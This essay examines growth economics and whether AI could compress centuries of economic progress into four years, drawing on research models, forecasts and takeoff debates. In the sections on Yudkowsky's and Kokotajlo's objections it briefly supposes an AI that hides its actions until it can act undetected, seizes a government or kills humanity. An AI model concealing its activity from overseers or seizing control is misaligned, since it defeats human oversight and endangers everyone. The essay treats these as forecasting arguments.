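The exponent λ is 1 if researchers never duplicate one another's work, and below 1 if they do. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is zero, a fixed number of researchers can keep technology growing at the same rate forever, as in Kremer's simple version. If β is 1 and nobody duplicates work, the number of researchers must double each time technology doubles to keep the growth rate the same.

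| Field | β | Researchers needed after each doubling of productivity, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 0.2 | 1.15 times as many |
| Whole US economy | 3 | 8 times as many |
| Maize and soybeans | 6 to 7 | 64 to 128 times as many |

Chips have the most famous decline but the lowest β. Their density doubled about 21 times over the period, and 15% more effort at each doubling compounds to an eighteenfold increase. Crop yields rose far less, but sustaining their growth took a much larger increase in effort per doubling.

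Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions whether "harder" is the right word, and why improvements of the same percentage should count as equally large. The objection works for chips but not for the whole economy. Doubling a chip with a billion transistors adds far more transistors than doubling one with a few thousand, and at a β of 0.2 a researcher adds more transistors than before. For the United States economy, β is estimated at about 3, and any value above 1 means that even the same absolute improvement is harder to achieve.

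That estimate depends on counting researchers correctly. Jones suspects that official figures miss a lot of research, including much of the work of starting new companies. If they missed a larger share in the past than they do today, the growth in research effort, and therefore β, would be smaller than it appears.

### Why more researchers bring only steady growth

Under the same equation, the growth rate can stay constant even while the research workforce grows rapidly. Suppose β is 3, there is no duplication, and technology improves by 1% a year. After 70 years technology has doubled, and because 2 cubed is 8, the same number of researchers would produce growth of only an eighth of 1% a year. But if the number of researchers has grown by 3% a year, there are eight times as many, so technology still improves by 1% a year.

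More generally, the growth rate stays constant when R^λ and A^β grow equally fast. This gives:

growth of technology = (λ/β) × growth of the number of researchers

In the long run, the number of researchers can't grow faster than the population. A country that doubles its share of researchers grows faster for a while and stays permanently richer as a result, but its growth rate eventually returns to its old level. The main difference between Jones's model and Kremer's is that growth in Jones's depends on how fast the population is growing rather than on its size.

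These results make the ancient acceleration harder to explain. If population stays at the limit that technology sets, and there is no duplication, Kremer's more general version makes the population growth rate proportional to *p* raised to the power 1 − β(1 − α), where 1 − α is land's share of output. With a β of zero the power is 1, which gives the hyperbola. With a β of 3 and Kremer's usual land share of one-third, the power is zero and population grows only exponentially. With the same β and a land share of one-tenth, the power is 0.7 and growth still accelerates. Ideas may also have been easier to find in farming societies than they are now, which would mean a lower β. If the feedback caused the early acceleration, either land's share was below one-third or β was below 3.

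Jones made a rough division of the 2% yearly growth in American income per person since the 1950s into its sources.

| Source of growth in US income per person | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| More education | 0.5 |
| More of the population in work | 0.2 |
| Better use of people's talents, as discrimination declined | 0.3 |
| A larger share of workers in research | 0.7 |
| Population growth | 0.3 |

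New ideas account for the last two rows, which total one percentage point. The number of researchers grew by about 3% a year, three times as fast as the labour force, but this produced only 1% growth. Jones assumed this three-to-one ratio rather than measuring it precisely, and he stresses that the figure for talent is also uncertain.

Population growth is the only source of growth that can continue indefinitely. Average schooling rose from about 4 years in 1900 to 13 by the end of the century and has since levelled off. Neither the share of people in work nor the share doing research can exceed 100%. If all these gains stopped and population kept growing by 1% a year, income per person would grow by about 0.3% a year. On this account, the last century's steady 2% growth came from several temporary increases that happened to follow and overlap one another. If population shrinks instead, technology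 in the model approaches a ceiling and then hardly improves.

Research employment is already growing more slowly. In the United States it grew by 3.4% a year from 1981 to 2003 and by 2.1% from 2003 to 2018. Across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, growth fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. Adding China and Russia almost removes the slowdown, though it is hard to know how much Chinese research in those years advanced the frontier rather than catching up with it.

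Many more people could work in research. Fewer than 10 million people worldwide do so full-time, about one or two in every thousand. Women were less than 12% of American inventors in 2016, and many gifted children in poor countries never get the education they need. But Jones calculates that having seven times as many researchers would eventually raise incomes by a factor of only 1.9. For growth to speed up again, the number of researchers would have to rise with output, as population once did. This is why economists are interested in machines that could do research.

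## What a four-year period would have to contain

World output grew about fiftyfold between 10,000 BCE and 1 CE, 59-fold between 1800 and 2000, and about a hundredfold between 1825 and 2025. To fit any of these rises into four years, output would have to grow each year by the fourth root of the factor, minus 1:

g = F^(1/4) − 1

For output to increase by a factor of *F* = 50 in four years, it would have to become 2.66 times as large every year, since the fourth root of 50 is 2.66. That is annual growth of *g* = 166%.

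| Rise to match in four years | Factor | Growth a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One doubling | 2 | 19% | 4 years |
| Morris's Western score, 10,000 BCE to 1 CE | 7.9 | 68% | 16 months |
| Output per person, 1800 to 2000 | 8.5 | 71% | 16 months |
| Morris's Western score, 1800 to 2000 | 17.9 | 106% | 12 months |
| Output, 10,000 BCE to 1 CE | 50 | 166% | 8.5 months |
| Output, 1800 to 2000 | 59 | 177% | 8 months |
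| Output, 1825 to 2025 | 100 | 216% | 7 months |
| Output, 1800 to 2000, corrected for new goods | 234 | 291% | 6 months |

Errors in the ancient figures affect the required growth rate less than they affect the factors themselves. If early output grew only 25-fold rather than fiftyfold, the required rate falls from 166% a year to 124%. Both rates are far above what economists call "explosive growth", which usually means world output growing by about 30% a year or more, roughly ten times the recent rate. Four years at 30% would multiply output by 2.9, and a fiftyfold rise would take fifteen years.

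No large economy has come close. China grew by a little under 60% in its fastest four years, from 2003 to 2007. Guyana more than tripled its output between 2019 and 2023, but it has fewer than a million people and had just begun pumping oil from large offshore fields.

The growth would also have to come from a different source. Population accounted for almost all the growth before the Common Era, and it can't rise 43-fold in four years. With population nearly flat, a 50-fold rise in output would require a 50-fold rise in output per person, which grew only 8.5-fold between 1800 and 2000.

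### Two easier targets

If "exceed" only means growing faster than the 1800 to 2000 average, most four-year periods in recent decades already qualify. That average is equivalent to 8.5% growth over four years. In De Long's figures, the world economy grew 17% in a typical four years between 1950 and 2000, and 13% at the slower pace of the 1980s. At today's rate of around 3% a year, it grows by the same percentage in less than three weeks as it did in four years of the ancient period.

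Measuring change by the amount added to output, instead of the factor by which output grows, gives a harder target, though still far below 166% a year. If output doubled once more, it would rise by slightly more than it has in the past two hundred years, or in the past twelve thousand. Doubling in four years takes growth of 19% a year. Four years could therefore add more to output than all of history has with a single doubling, while matching the proportional change of the last two centuries would take six or seven.

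### Christiano's four-year doubling test

A four-year doubling is also the basis of the best-known test of how suddenly AI will transform the economy. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had classified possible "takeoffs" to advanced AI by their length: decades or centuries for slow, months or years for moderate, and minutes to days for fast. But it was unclear when a takeoff would start or finish. In his essay *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), Christiano made a prediction that people could check: world output would double over some complete four-year period before it first doubled within one year, and an eight-year doubling would come before a two-year one. He called this a slow takeoff, though it requires growth about six times as fast as today's.

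The growth needn't be even across the four years. Output would also double if it grew by 3% in the first year, 10% in the second, 20% in the third and 47% in the fourth. People might therefore not be sure that a four-year doubling was under way until it was nearly complete.

Smooth acceleration passes the test easily. On a hyperbolic curve, each doubling takes 1/2^b as long as the one before. The curve fails the test only if that fraction is less than a quarter, which requires a *b* above 2. Kremer's model has a *b* of 1, and Roodman estimated 0.55. Hanson forecasts a switch from doublings of fifteen or twenty years to doublings of about two weeks, which could fail the test unless the new mode took several years to take over.

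AI Impacts found the two sudden accelerations between 10,000 and 3000 BCE by searching for past failures of this test. For each date, it checked how long output had taken to double and whether any earlier doubling had taken at most four times as long.

The earlier acceleration was a doubling over 6,000 years, so it counts as a failure only if output had never before doubled within 24,000 years. AI Impacts estimated that a doubling would have taken about 45,000 years at the pace of the 15,000 years before 10,000 BCE. This estimate extrapolates from guesses, because nobody has direct evidence about output that long ago.

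The later doubling, which took a thousand years, may also pass the test. It does if output grew as fast as population in HYDE's figures, because earlier doublings would then have taken less than four times as long.

The Industrial Revolution also passes this test, because each doubling in Christiano's list took at least a quarter as long as the one before. If AI took the world from today's growth rate to a one-year doubling without a four-year doubling first, the change would be more abrupt, relative to what preceded it, than industrialisation was.

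### Yudkowsky's objection

In 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued with Christiano at length in writing about whether economic output would double over four years before it first doubled in one. Yudkowsky mainly expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until a superintelligent AI killed everyone within seconds. If the AI then consumed the solar system in a few days, he was willing to call that the first one-year doubling, but he saw no reason to expect a four-year doubling before it.

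Part of his argument is that regulation and habit keep weaker AI from affecting output much. He noted that scientists could already design a vaccine in a day and that bureaucracy took up nearly all the remaining time, so designing one in an hour would change little. The economy would stay on trend until an AI could get around those obstacles altogether.

He also denied that a system with 95% of a later system's technology must have about 95% of its effects. Chimpanzees have most of the biological equipment behind human intelligence, but less than a tenth of humanity's effect on the world. Thresholds can also affect motives. An AI that could hide only 95% of what it was doing would have good reason to wait until it could hide everything before acting.

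Christiano had anticipated the chimpanzee example. He argued that evolution was not selecting for the ability to build power stations, so it is unsurprising that this ability appeared suddenly as a by-product of something else. AI developers are trying to make their systems useful, and qualities that people deliberately improve tend to rise more steadily. Yudkowsky answered that the human case still proves that a small change in design can produce a huge gain in general ability, whatever evolution was selecting for.

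The chimpanzee example shows that a jump is possible, but it is little help in judging how likely one is when companies can sell each improvement as they make it. How fast those sales grow also matters. Christiano later worked through a simple case in which AI can do anything people can, so total output is human output plus AI output. In the table, human output stays at 100 and AI output triples every year.

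| Year | AI output | Total output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 101 |
| 1 | 4 | 104 |
| 2 | 11 | 111 |
| 3 | 33 | 133 |
| 4 | 100 | 200 |
| 5 | 300 | 400 |

Total output nearly doubles in the first four years, and a little growth in human output would complete the doubling. Total output doubles again in the fifth year, so this economy barely passes the test. If AI output grew tenfold a year instead, the first one-year doubling would start when AI output was 12.5. The economy would have grown by only an eighth in the previous four years, so it would fail the test.

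The outcome therefore depends on whether AI output grows faster or slower than about threefold a year as it approaches the size of the human economy. Christiano thought it was growing faster than that when he wrote, but he expected it to slow for several reasons, especially because people and AI systems would produce more together than separately. He also thought that AI revenue of tens of trillions of dollars a year before the transformation would almost guarantee a pass, whereas tens or hundreds of billions would leave the answer open.

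He first put the chance of a failure at 30% and later raised it to between 40% and 50%. But he thought nearly all the failures would be narrow, and put the chance of a sudden jump of the kind Yudkowsky describes at less than 10%. World output has stayed on trend so far, but this does little to settle the dispute because both expected normal growth while AI was still a small part of the economy.

### Kokotajlo's objection

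Daniel Kokotajlo, corresponding author for AI Impacts' search for precedents, came to think that world output was the wrong measure to watch. He cares most about the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI, and he thinks this could easily come before growth speeds up. Raising world output means making AI cheaper than workers, designing new products and building factories. One very capable system might be enough to take control of a government, even if it cost a million dollars a day to run. Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in about two years, which is within a four-year period.

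Kokotajlo supported this with the history of European empires. By 1700 Europeans ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, but world output still seemed to be on its old path and its growth did not speed up much until around 1850, so someone relying on growth figures would have missed the conquest.

Christiano replied that the figures for the leading countries already looked strange. The population of what is now the United Kingdom grew by 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500, 0.39% between 1500 and 1700, and 0.76% between 1700 and 1820. Even 0.14% is fast by ancient standards, since growth at that rate from 5000 BCE to 1000 CE would have multiplied a population about 4,000-fold. Kokotajlo accepted that the example supported his view less than he had thought. Both considered the output of the most advanced countries a better early sign than world output.

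His wider point still holds, because output measures how much is produced, not who controls it. Yudkowsky forecasts that the most drastic change in human history would come in a year of 5% growth. A four-year period could therefore have larger political effects than any earlier one and still meet none of the targets in the first table.

### Claims about compressed progress

Many forecasts compare the coming years with a longer stretch of ordinary progress instead of using output. Two hundred years of progress in four would be fifty years of progress per calendar year.

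*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives the most detailed version. It argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade. A century of progress here means the science, technology and ideas the world would otherwise produce by 2125 at the pace of the last hundred years. To illustrate this, the paper compresses 1925 to 2025 into ten years. In this version, the first nonstop flight across the Pacific happens in late 1925 and the moon landing in mid-1929. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

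People and institutions would probably speed up much less than technology. Living through a tenfold acceleration would be like being awake for an hour and forty minutes a day while technology advanced at its usual pace. With a fiftyfold acceleration, the waking day would be 20 minutes, and the 13-day Cuban missile crisis would last about six hours.

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, focuses his forecast mostly on biology and medicine. He expects 50 to 100 years of progress in the 5 to 10 years after the arrival of "powerful AI". He defines this as AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, with millions of copies running at 10 to 100 times human speed. He thinks that roughly one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, drives more than half of biology's progress, and that AI could make such discoveries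 at least ten times as often. The results might include the end of most cancer and a lifespan of about 150 years. Doubling the lifespan would nearly match the 2.2-fold rise in life expectancy between 1800 and 2000.

Amodei also says he is open to a thousand years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of a hundred years of progress in one year. He can hold both views because he expects an unavoidable delay while experiments run and researchers build equipment, after which a great deal of work could finish at once. That delay would take up a larger share of a four-year period than of a ten-year one, so four years wouldn't necessarily bring a proportional share of the thousand years of progress.

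Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, prefers to compare AI with the Industrial Revolution. *AI Will Be '10 Times Bigger Than the Industrial Revolution'* (Crouse, 2025) reports that he predicts a change ten times bigger and "maybe 10 times faster". In The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*, he leaves out the "maybe" and expects the change to unfold over a decade instead of a century. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) quotes nearly the same comparison from a talk there.

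| Claim | What counts as progress | Stated compression | Years of progress per calendar year | Compared with 200 years in four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | Science, technology and ideas | 100 years in under 10 | over 10 | at least a fifth |
| Amodei, main forecast | Biology and medicine | 50–100 years in 5–10 | about 10 | about a fifth |
| Amodei, outer possibility | Biology | 1,000 years in 5–10 | 100–200 | 2 to 4 times |
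| Cotra, 2022 | Science | 1,000 years in 5–10 | 100–200 | 2 to 4 times |
| Hassabis | Ten Industrial Revolutions | 1,000 years in 10 | 100 | twice |
| Cotra, 2026 | How different the world is | 10,000 years in 25 | 400 | 8 times |

In the two most carefully argued forecasts, each year brings about ten years of progress. At that rate, four years would bring about forty years of progress, a fifth of the two hundred needed, and the full two hundred would take about two decades.

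The claims that seem to exceed the target are based on years that aren't comparable to those since 1800. Cotra's ten thousand years run from the hunter-gatherers to the present, and most of them brought very little growth. World output has risen roughly 60,000-fold over that time, so repeating the rise in twenty-five years would take average growth of about 55% a year. Four years at that rate would multiply output by about six, well short of the 59-fold rise between 1800 and 2000. Cotra didn't express her claim in output, and growth could be much faster than average towards the end of the twenty-five years, but "400 years per year" greatly exaggerates how her claim compares with the last two centuries.

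Hassabis's phrase is even harder to convert into a growth rate. World output rose about 3.2-fold in the nineteenth century, a gain of 2.2 times its starting level. If "ten times" means ten times that gain, output would rise 23-fold in a decade, or 37% a year. If it means ten such centuries of growth in a decade, output would rise 3.2-fold every year, or 220%, which is enough to match the last two hundred years of growth in four. He probably meant to convey scale rather than to forecast either figure.

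In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, the United States and China agree to slow AI down. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report that output is growing by about 85% a year by 2032–33, and that countries then cap growth at one doubling a year. Four years at 85% would multiply output by about 12, and four years at the cap by 16. Either would exceed the rise in output per person between 1800 and 2000, but would be less than a third of the rise in total output. The scenario is a proposal, and Kokotajlo and his colleagues give it or something like it only a 5 to 20% chance. Kokotajlo also expects social change to lag far behind the technology, because people will still think at the same speed.

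### What economists and forecasters expect

Surveys of economists give far lower figures. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) collected forecasts of American growth from 69 economists, 52 specialists in AI and AI policy, 38 forecasters with outstanding records ("superforecasters") and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. Respondents gave one forecast based on everything they believed and others that assumed particular levels of AI progress.

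In the "rapid" case, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical work by 2030, does years of research in months or days, and controls robots that can work in any home or factory. The table gives the median forecasts of yearly growth for 2045–49.

| Group | Overall forecast | If AI progress is rapid | Middle 80% of outcomes, if rapid | Growth over four years at the rapid median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
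| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% | 15% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% | 17% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% | 19% |
| AI specialists | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% | 23% |

Even the top of the AI specialists' range is less than half the rate needed for a four-year doubling. The economists' 3.5% is below the American average of 4.06% between 1951 and 1973, and the economists gave the rapid case only a 14% chance. But the 90th percentile of the AI specialists' combined forecasts reached 10%, the highest value the analysis allowed, and a few individuals forecast much higher growth.

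These forecasts cover one rich country, and world growth is usually higher because poorer countries are catching up. The sample may also be unusual, since only about 3% of the experts Karger and colleagues contacted completed the survey. Adjusting the economists' answers for experience and region made little difference, but people willing to spend eight hours on a survey might differ from their colleagues in other ways.

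The forecasts are striking because respondents had to assume the technology would work. An economist who imagines AI finishing years of research in days, and still predicts 3.5% growth, must believe that very little of the gain would reach output. Karger and colleagues found that most of the disagreement among forecasters was about the economic effects of capable AI rather than how fast AI would improve. The economist Tom Cunningham had concluded the opposite in 2025. If Karger and colleagues are right, new evidence that AI is improving quickly would not by itself make the forecasts agree.

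The economists' most common reason for expecting modest growth was that earlier technologies, such as electricity and the personal computer, took decades to raise productivity. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the same survey, several also doubted that a developed economy could sustain growth above 10%, because none ever has. History supports expecting modest growth from most technologies, but the same reasoning would have misled a forecaster in 1750, when no economy had sustained growth of 2% either.

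Estimates from published models vary even more than the survey respondents' answers. In their review of earlier work, Karger and colleagues cite Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term. Anton Korinek modelled an economy with AI as capable as people, in which productivity could grow by more than 18% a year, almost enough to double it in four years. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at about 50% if people develop AI that can broadly replace human labour. That condition and the long deadline make it a much weaker claim than a forecast of a fifty-fold rise in four years.

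### What interest rates imply

Long-term interest rates offer a check that doesn't depend on surveys. People who expect to be far richer later have less reason to save now, so borrowers must offer them more. A standard formula for this is:

r = ρ + γg

Here *r* is the interest rate after inflation, *ρ* is people's impatience, *g* is expected growth in their spending, and *γ* measures how quickly extra money loses value to them as they get richer. With an impatience of 1% and a *γ* of 1, expected growth of 2% a year gives an interest rate of 3%, and expected growth of 30% gives 31%. Expecting extinction would also raise rates, because people have little reason to save for a future they won't see. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued in 2023 that low long-term rates therefore showed that investors expected neither explosive growth nor extinction soon.

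Thirty-year inflation-protected US government bonds yielded roughly 2.5% a year in 2025, far below 31%. But the formula assumes that everyone is certain about growth. If investors instead saw a 10% chance that explosive growth or extinction would make the money from a thirty-year bond almost worthless to them, they would pay about 10% less for the bond, which would raise its yield by only about a third of a percentage point a year. A 50% chance would add 2.3 points, and a 95% chance about 10.

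Yields of 2.5% therefore rule out near-certainty among investors, but they are consistent with investors seeing either no chance or a one-in-ten chance, because government borrowing and changes in saving regularly move yields by more than a third of a point.

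## How AI could raise the growth rate

Since the demographic transition, extra output has no longer led to more people and therefore more ideas. AI could restore that feedback if computers and robots can do the work of people, because companies could then turn output into more workers and researchers by buying machines, whatever happens to the birth rate. The workforce would also grow faster, since a child takes about twenty years to become a worker, while a program can be copied in seconds once there is a computer to run it on.

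*Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson, 2021) extended Roodman's work by asking whether world output could grow by 30% a year. In the full report, published by Coefficient Giving, Davidson argued that for most of the last ten thousand years labour was what economists call "accumulable", meaning that higher output led to more of it, as with capital and technology. He argued that AI able to replace workers would make labour accumulable again. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), a later review of the arguments, reports that he gave explosive growth this century a 30% chance if sufficiently advanced AI arrives.

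### When growth accelerates, holds steady or fades

Erdil and Besiroglu's simplest model treats labour as something people can build:

Y = A·K^m

*A* is technology. *K* is the stock of everything that investment can add to, including factories, machines, and the computers and robots that do the work. The exponent *m* is 1 if twice as much of everything in *K* produces twice as much output. It is lower if something nobody can build, such as land, holds production back. Technology improves as in Jones's equation, except that research effort now grows with output instead of with population. Growth then accelerates if:

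λ/β + m > 1

The ratio λ/β, whose terms come from Jones's equation, is the number of times technology can double for each doubling of research effort before progress slows. Erdil and Besiroglu take a value of 0.32 for the US economy from Bloom and colleagues. At that value, doubling research effort eventually makes technology 25% better. The table shows the effect of doubling both research effort and everything in *K*.

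| *m* | Output from doubling *K* alone | Output with better technology too | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 times | 2.50 times | accelerates |
| 0.68 | 1.60 times | 2.00 times | holds steady |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 1.77 times | fades |
| 0.3 | 1.23 times | 1.54 times | fades |

The last row roughly represents today's economy, where people still do most of the work and *K* includes only ordinary capital. Growth in that economy fades unless the population keeps rising, as Jones found. If machines can replace workers, *m* rises to near 1, and growth accelerates even though ideas are getting harder to find.

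Most of that change comes from automating production rather than research. Trammell and Korinek's *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* reaches a similar result across a range of models. Fully automating production would raise the growth rate dramatically by itself. Automating research would speed up the transformation but might not cause it alone.

AI's effect on growth depends on how completely it automates work. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones modelled AI as the latest stage in the long process of automating tasks one after another. In some versions of their model, output becomes infinite. In others, growth stays modest even when nearly everything is automated, because the remaining tasks limit it. Erdil and Besiroglu add that if good institutions drive growth more than the number of workers and researchers does, a larger AI workforce might achieve less than the model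 predicts.

Even without new ideas, growth can rise to a much faster, steady rate if investment can buy AI workers as well as ordinary capital. The rate depends on how much the economy saves and how much an AI worker costs. Erdil and Besiroglu calculated that growth exceeds 30% a year if each AI worker costs less than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the fraction of output saved. For an economy that saves 20% of its output, the limit is about $15,000.

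That matches their estimate of the actual cost. Their best guess was that the human brain does the equivalent of 10^15 calculations a second, and they priced the hardware needed to match it. The estimate assumes that AI software will be as efficient as the brain, but nobody knows whether it will be. In the same model, a fiftyfold rise in four years would require AI workers that cost about $2,800 each.

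The formula also lets cheap workers make up for missing factories to an implausible degree. If 30% of investment goes into ordinary capital, an economy growing at 30% a year in this model has buildings and machines worth only about ten weeks of output. Those in the US are worth more than two years of output. A better estimate has to account for how fast industry could physically copy itself.

### Three loops with different delays

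*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes three feedback loops through which AI could speed up its own progress: writing better AI software, designing better chips, and helping to make more chips. Making more chips is part of a wider loop in which robots and factories make more robots and factories.

| Loop | What goes in | What comes out | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
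| AI software | AI researchers, and experiments on existing chips | AI that is more capable or cheaper to run | little for small improvements, three months or more for a new training run |
| Chip design | AI researchers, prototypes and new factory equipment | more computing per chip | years |
| Production | factories, robots, energy and materials | more chips, robots, factories and power stations | about a year per doubling, if everything is automated |

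The loops can reinforce one another. Better software, for example, earns more money, which pays for more chips, which run more AI researchers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that the strengths of such loops add up, so together they can sustain an acceleration that none could sustain alone.

### The software loop

The software feedback loop has the shortest delay because a developer can run better software on the chips it already has. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* proposes testing whether the quality of algorithms at least doubles when research effort doubles and the number of chips stays the same.

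Suppose AI does all AI research, and software that is twice as good lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Let *r* be the number of times software quality can double before the number of researchers must double to keep up the pace. This is the ratio λ/β again, but for AI software instead of the whole economy. If *r* is 2, two doublings of quality provide four times as many researchers when only twice as many are needed to keep progress steady, so progress speeds up. If *r* is 0.5, one doubling of quality provides twice as many researchers when four times as many are needed, so progress slows down.

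The table assumes that researchers never duplicate one another's work and that the first doubling of quality takes six months.

| *r* | Length of the first four doublings, in months | Quality after four years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1 | infinite after 20 months |
| 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 256 times as high |
| 0.5 | 6, 12, 24, 48 | 9 times as high |

An *r* of 0.5 still brings a ninefold improvement in four years, so even a weakening feedback loop can matter a great deal. The infinity in the first row means the equation no longer describes anything real.

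The most prominent recent assessment is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki. It uses estimates of *r* by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who compared the number of people publishing in three areas of AI research with the progress in each. Their central estimates were between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues average the results, start from a doubling time of 4.5 months, and calculate that each doubling would take 76% as long as the last. After about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today.

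That calculation uses an average λ of 1.40, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their progress. But researchers duplicate some of each other's work, so λ should be below 1. If λ is 1 and *r* stays the same, a tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17.

The value of *r* is very uncertain. In two of the three areas, the 90% range includes values below 1, at which progress would fade. The data also come from years when developers were buying far more computing power, so some of the apparent gain from research may have come from the extra chips. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that the estimates leave out many improvements made after a model's initial training, so the true value could be higher.

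AI could do the work of millions of researchers from the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10^13 tokens (words or parts of words) a day. In one test of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens on work lasting up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI could run 20 million AI researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million allowing for error. The world has fewer than 10 million full-time human researchers. The estimate assumes that AI as good as a top researcher would cost no more to run than today's models, and it doesn't cover how many experiments 20 million researchers could run on a fixed number of chips.

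The time each round of the feedback loop takes matters as much as the returns. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that growth can reach infinity only if that time rapidly approaches zero. If each round needs a three-month training run, four years allow at most sixteen rounds. Growth could still be faster than exponential, but it would stay finite. Ord argues that economic models have made the most extreme outcomes look easier to reach than they are.

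AI may also speed up only some parts of the work. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of code that uses 50% of a chip's capacity. However good the AI researchers are, they can at most double that figure. Progress would then speed up briefly and slow down again when the easy improvements ran out.

### The chip loop

Chip research has a much higher estimated return than software research. Bloom and colleagues' β of 0.2 implies an *r* of 5 if researchers never duplicate work, so chip performance could double five times before the industry needed twice the research effort to maintain its pace. But that estimate measures research effort in dollars, which pay for equipment as well as researchers. Chan and colleagues point out that the return to adding researchers alone would be lower.

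Over four years, the delay largely cancels this advantage. Engineers have to test a new design, a factory has to install the equipment to make it, and data centres then have to replace their old chips. If that takes two years, only two rounds fit into four years. AI might finish the design work in a week, but most of the remaining steps are part of the production loop.

### Factories and robots

AI software can give legal advice or prove theorems without any new factories. But people also spend money on houses, food, transport and heating, so total output could hardly rise fiftyfold unless machines made many times more physical goods.

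In the Forethought podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and William MacAskill discuss three phases of what they call an industrial explosion. AI first directs human workers, then robots and factories build copies of themselves, and finally machines assemble products atom by atom. They argue the case for self-improvement is stronger in physical industry than in software. One reason is that production doesn't need *r* to be above 1. If two identical factories make twice as much as one, industry can keep growing at the same percentage rate without new ideas, at least until materials or land run short.

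The growth rate depends on how long the copying takes. *AI Industrial Takeoff*, the first part of a series by Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, contrasts most economists, who expect AI to add a few percentage points to growth at best, with Carl Shulman, Davidson and Hadshar, who have described something much more radical. Binder tried to settle the matter using US government input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. A steel mill, for example, needs ore, electricity and machinery, and the machinery maker needs steel. From these tables, one can calculate how fast the whole system could reproduce itself if robots and computers did all the work.

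An industry's payback time is how long its equipment takes to produce enough to replace itself, including everything its suppliers need. If all the output goes into new equipment and that equipment starts work at once, the doubling time is about 70% of the payback time. Output could therefore double every eight months only if every essential industry had a payback time of less than a year. With current technology, energy has the longest payback time, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the fourth part of the series.

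Binder (2026) concludes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. He calculates a doubling time of 15 months if robots and computers replace workers at their estimated cost, and 10.5 months if all factories also run day and night. The table compares these with slower and faster rates. Hanson's row comes from his 2001 economic model, in which growth rises from 4.3% to about 40% a year once machines can do most jobs.

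| | Doubling time | Rise in four years |
|---|---|---|
| Explosive growth, at 30% a year | 2.6 years | 2.9-fold |
| Hanson's 2001 model | 2.1 years | 3.8-fold |
| Binder, workers replaced at estimated cost | 15 months | 9-fold |
| Binder, with factories running day and night | 10.5 months | 24-fold |
| Pace needed to match 10,000 BCE to 1 CE | 8.5 months | 50-fold |
| Pace needed to match 1800 to 2000 | 8 months | 59-fold |
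| World stock of AI chips, at its recent pace | 7 months | 116-fold |

Both of Binder's results exceed the 8.5-fold rise in output per person between 1800 and 2000, but neither matches the rise in total output in either long period. The faster one would match the rise in total output from 1800 to 2000 if the underlying growth rate were only about 30% higher.

*The AI Industrial Explosion*, the third part of the series, describes ways to raise that rate. An automated economy wouldn't need the buildings and services that exist only for human workers. It could bring average factories up to the standard of the best, build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, and choose methods that use more labour, which would be plentiful. Construction delays would lower the rate, and they matter more as growth gets faster, because two years is too long to wait for a power station when the economy doubles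 every eight months.

These figures are also maximums, because they assume that the economy puts all its output back into the industries that reproduce it. Anything spent on food, holidays or housing slows growth. If the economy had 24 times as many furnaces and robots but people lived much as they did before, daily life would have changed less than it did over the last two hundred years.

The initial size of automated industry also matters. If it is 1% of the economy and doubles every year, it adds only about 15% to total output in four years. The four-year period would have to begin after automated industry already made up most of the economy. Nobody has built such an industry on any scale, and Binder's tables describe factories designed for human workers.

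Cunningham and colleagues report that the stock of AI chips already doubles every seven months. That is fast enough to match the growth of the last two centuries in four years, but it doesn't show that a whole economy could grow that fast. Chips are a small part of world output, and the companies that make them can draw workers, electricity and money from the rest of the economy, which a loop that made up the whole economy couldn't do.

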